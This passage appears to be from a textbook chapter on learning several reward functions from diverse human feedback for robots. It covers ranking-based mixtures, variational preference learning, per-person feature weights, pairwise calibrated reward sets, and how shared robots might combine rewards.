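An example from Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, concerns a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf is for cooked meals, the middle one is for fruit but is so full that the robot may knock something off, and the bottom one is for toys. Imagine two crowds whose members make no errors:

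| | Half the raters | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First crowd | top > middle > bottom | bottom > middle > top |
| Second crowd | top > bottom > middle | middle > bottom > top |

Both crowds split 50:50 on every pair of shelves. The first crowd needs one policy for the top shelf and one for the bottom, while the second needs one for the top and one for the middle. We couldn't tell the crowds apart from anonymous comparisons, however many we collected. But if each rater ranks all three shelves, a few rankings are enough, because raters in the first crowd always put the middle shelf second and those in the other crowd never do.

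Some mixtures are easier to recover than others. Comparisons were enough for the earlier group of 60 and 40 error-free raters because everybody agreed on one pair. But comparisons don't guarantee recovery, even with unlimited data.

Rankings do come with a guarantee if raters make errors of a particular kind. In the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, a rater picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what is left, and so on. Each pick has a probability proportional to the exponential of the option's reward. If a share αₘ of the rankings comes from reward Rₘ, the probability of a ranking ξ₁ > ξ₂ > … > ξ_K is

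$$P = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R_m(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R_m(\xi_j)}}$$

Myers and colleagues extended a theorem by Zhao and colleagues to robot learning, where raters see a different small set of clips each time. With unlimited rankings of K clips, the data determine the M rewards and their shares, apart from rare coincidences and the usual added constants, if

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

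where the half brackets mean rounding down. Rankings of six clips are therefore enough for two rewards, and rankings of eight are enough for six. Shorter rankings may also work, since the theorem gives only a sufficient condition. In one simulation, the method learned a mixture of five rewards well from rankings of six clips.

A mixture also allows for people who are inconsistent for good reasons. Myers and colleagues mention a driver who is usually timid but drives more aggressively when in a hurry. PREC would have to put this person in one group, whereas a mixture of rankings can attribute the person's answers to different rewards.

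### Testing rankings on people

In simulations with two equally valid rewards, a model with one reward stopped improving as it received more rankings, while a model with two kept getting closer to the true rewards. The team also picked the sets of clips they expected to be most informative, as Bıyık and colleagues had done for comparisons. On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, this method needed about 35% fewer rankings than random selection to predict answers equally well.

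The first human study used the same game. For each ranking, the 24 participants each received one of two instructions, to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, and the software had no record of which. Choosing the sets by expected information again reduced the number of rankings needed by about 35%.

For the second study, the team filmed a physical Fetch robot putting the banana away in 351 ways. The 26 participants worked in pairs, and the software didn't know which member of a pair had answered. They followed their own preferences about the shelves, so this study is better evidence about real disagreement. Both studies measured how well the model predicted ten further rankings. Well-chosen sets made learning faster at first, but by the end they reduced the number of rankings needed by only about 10%. The robot didn't carry out a policy trained on the learned rewards.

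The engineer has to choose the number of rewards in advance, and guessing too high seems safer than guessing too low. When the true number was five, models with five or seven rewards predicted best, and only the single-reward model did significantly worse.

Ranking six clips takes more effort than comparing two. In the shelf example, three ordinary comparisons would work as well if we knew that the same person had answered all three. The temporary session codes mentioned earlier could show this.

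### Inferring a person's tastes from a few answers

Variational preference learning, or VPL, uses such links to give each person a personal reward without sorting people into groups. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train two networks together. An encoder takes several comparisons by one person and outputs a bell-shaped distribution over codes that might describe their tastes. A reward network takes the robot's situation and a code drawn from this distribution, and predicts the person's other answers with the Bradley–Terry model. A penalty keeps the codes close to a common distribution, much as in Xue and colleagues' method.

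The policy also takes the code as an input. A new user answers a few questions, the encoder infers a code, and the robot changes its behaviour without retraining.

Comparisons leave the scale of each person's reward open, which caused trouble when one policy had to learn from many codes at once. Some codes produced much larger rewards than others. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced the reward of a situation with the average probability that the person would prefer it to other situations in the data:

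$$\tilde r(s, z) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{s' \in C} P(s \succ s' \mid z)$$

Here z is the code and C is a sample of situations. This number lies between 0 and 1. It is a Borda count for one person, so it discards some information about how strongly they feel. This loss matters less here than in a pooled reward, because nobody is weighing this person's wishes against anyone else's.

All the robots and users in the control experiments were simulated:

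| Task | How users differed | What a single reward led to |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | Which of two places to go to | A wrong place, between their goals |
| Arm moving a box | Which of two spots to put it in | One of the spots, regardless of the user |
| Mobile robot putting away a bowl | How they ranked five locations | The majority's favourite, a desk |
| Tidying a kitchen | Whether to sort by material or by use | One way of sorting for everybody |

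VPL had a higher success rate than the single reward in all four tasks. In the maze, it came close to a policy that was given each user's goal. It also beat the alternatives with ten goals in the maze and with 100 users of the bowl-carrying robot. Selecting questions by expected information roughly halved the number needed to reach the same performance. VPL needed more questions in the kitchen because many of them concerned objects that all users agreed on.

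Kim and colleagues found that their own version of VPL did worse than PREC. This is compatible with Poddar and colleagues' results because the studies used different data. Poddar and colleagues trained on 5,000 to 10,000 sets of answers and mostly used a few sharply different types of user, while Kim and colleagues had 30 users with 50 or 100 labels each. Kim and colleagues had also adapted VPL to good/bad labels, so their test doesn't show how the original version would have done.

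A robot trained with VPL is harder to check than one with a single reward, even though VPL stores everything in one policy network. The network can behave differently for every code, so a safety test would have to cover the whole range of codes that users might produce.

### Describing new people with a few weights

Barreto and colleagues use a simpler description of a person. Their model learns a shared list of features from many raters, and each person's reward is a weighted sum of those features:

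$$r_h(x) = w_{h1}\,\phi_1(x) + w_{h2}\,\phi_2(x) + \dots + w_{hd}\,\phi_d(x)$$

Here φ₁ to φ_d are the features of behaviour x, and the w's are the weights for person h. In our cup handover example, an engineer chose the features, which were speed and clearance. In this model, a neural network learns the features from comparisons, so raters don't have to explain what they care about. For a new user, the software freezes the features and fits only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which software can solve reliably with little data.

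The tests used text and simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 properties, such as length. With ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. It adapted well with 30 comparisons, and more helped only slightly. The features had to come from data that identified the raters. A pooled reward with only its last layer refitted to each new user predicted no better than the unadjusted one.

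Their theory also bears on how to spend a labelling budget. Suppose m raters give n answers each, and we use these to estimate how well a reward model predicts the whole population. The typical sampling error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{W/n + B}{m}}$$

where W measures how much the model's loss varies within one person's answers, and B how much its average loss varies between people. With W = 0.09 and B = 0.01, for example:

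| Raters | Answers from each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.033 |
| 10 | unlimited | 0.032 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.010 |

Asking the same ten people more questions soon stops helping, because the sample still includes only ten people. But a model that learns each rater's weights needs several answers from each, so a team that wants personal rewards can't ask each rater only one question.

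The same analysis shows that personal rewards are a mistake when everybody has the same preferences. In that case, a model that distinguishes between people can't predict better than one that doesn't, and it will generally need more data to do equally well. A robot could therefore use everybody's labels together to learn not to hit people, and use personal weights only for matters of taste.

### Matching the vote without knowing the voters

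A team that has only anonymous comparisons and can't collect rankings can still aim for a set of rewards that split in the same proportions as the raters. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call a weighted set of rewards "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of options, the weighted share of rewards that score one option higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If raters split 60:40, rewards with 60% of the weight should score the majority's choice higher.

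A small set of rewards can come close to matching the population's vote shares, for the same reason that a small opinion poll can. If we could pick k raters at random and use their true rewards, the squared difference between their vote share and the whole population's on any pair would average at most 1/(4k), however large the population. With 25 rewards, the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is much harder. Halpern and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always do it, even if it knows every vote share exactly.

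The practical method adds one reward at a time. It fits the first reward to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, and it readjusts all the weights after every addition. In tests on four collections of text comparisons, three of them labelled by people, two to four rewards matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward could if it assigned all the votes in each comparison to one option.

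That comparison understates a little what one reward can represent, because a single Bradley–Terry reward can predict a 63:37 split by giving the two options slightly different values. But a policy that maximises this reward will choose the more popular option every time, so the comparison does reflect how a robot with one reward would behave.

A calibrated set of rewards may still represent the wrong tastes. In the shelf example, rewards that fit the second crowd also match the first crowd's votes on every pair. A team could therefore get a perfect calibration score and still release policies for the top and middle shelves to people who wanted the top or the bottom one.

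Halpern and colleagues also proved that a team can remove the rewards that disagree most with the population without losing much calibration. This protects users from strange rewards that no rater would endorse, but it could also remove a reward that reflects a real minority's views. Once the set is ready, users can choose a policy, or the system can pick one at random in proportion to the weights. Random choice adds variety to a chatbot's stories, but people may find it hard to live with a robot that puts the fruit somewhere different each day.

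### When people have to share one behaviour

Using several policies can't settle a disagreement when one action affects several people, as the robot's speed does in the care home's corridor. A family that shares a kitchen needs the banana on one shelf, and people who share a home with an Astro robot have to accept one parking place.

Even so, the robot can learn several rewards before it combines them into one. If the care home's managers have separate rewards for the residents who are waiting and those who are walking, they can see how much each group would lose at each speed and apply a rule such as a minimum for everyone. They couldn't see those losses from a pooled reward. The conflict also disappears while nobody is walking in the corridor, so the robot can then follow the waiting residents' reward, provided it can reliably detect people and slow down when somebody appears.

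A robot also needs a default reward for people who have no personal weights or group in its software. These include visitors it can't identify, new owners who haven't answered any questions yet, and anyone who doesn't want the robot to keep a record of their preferences.
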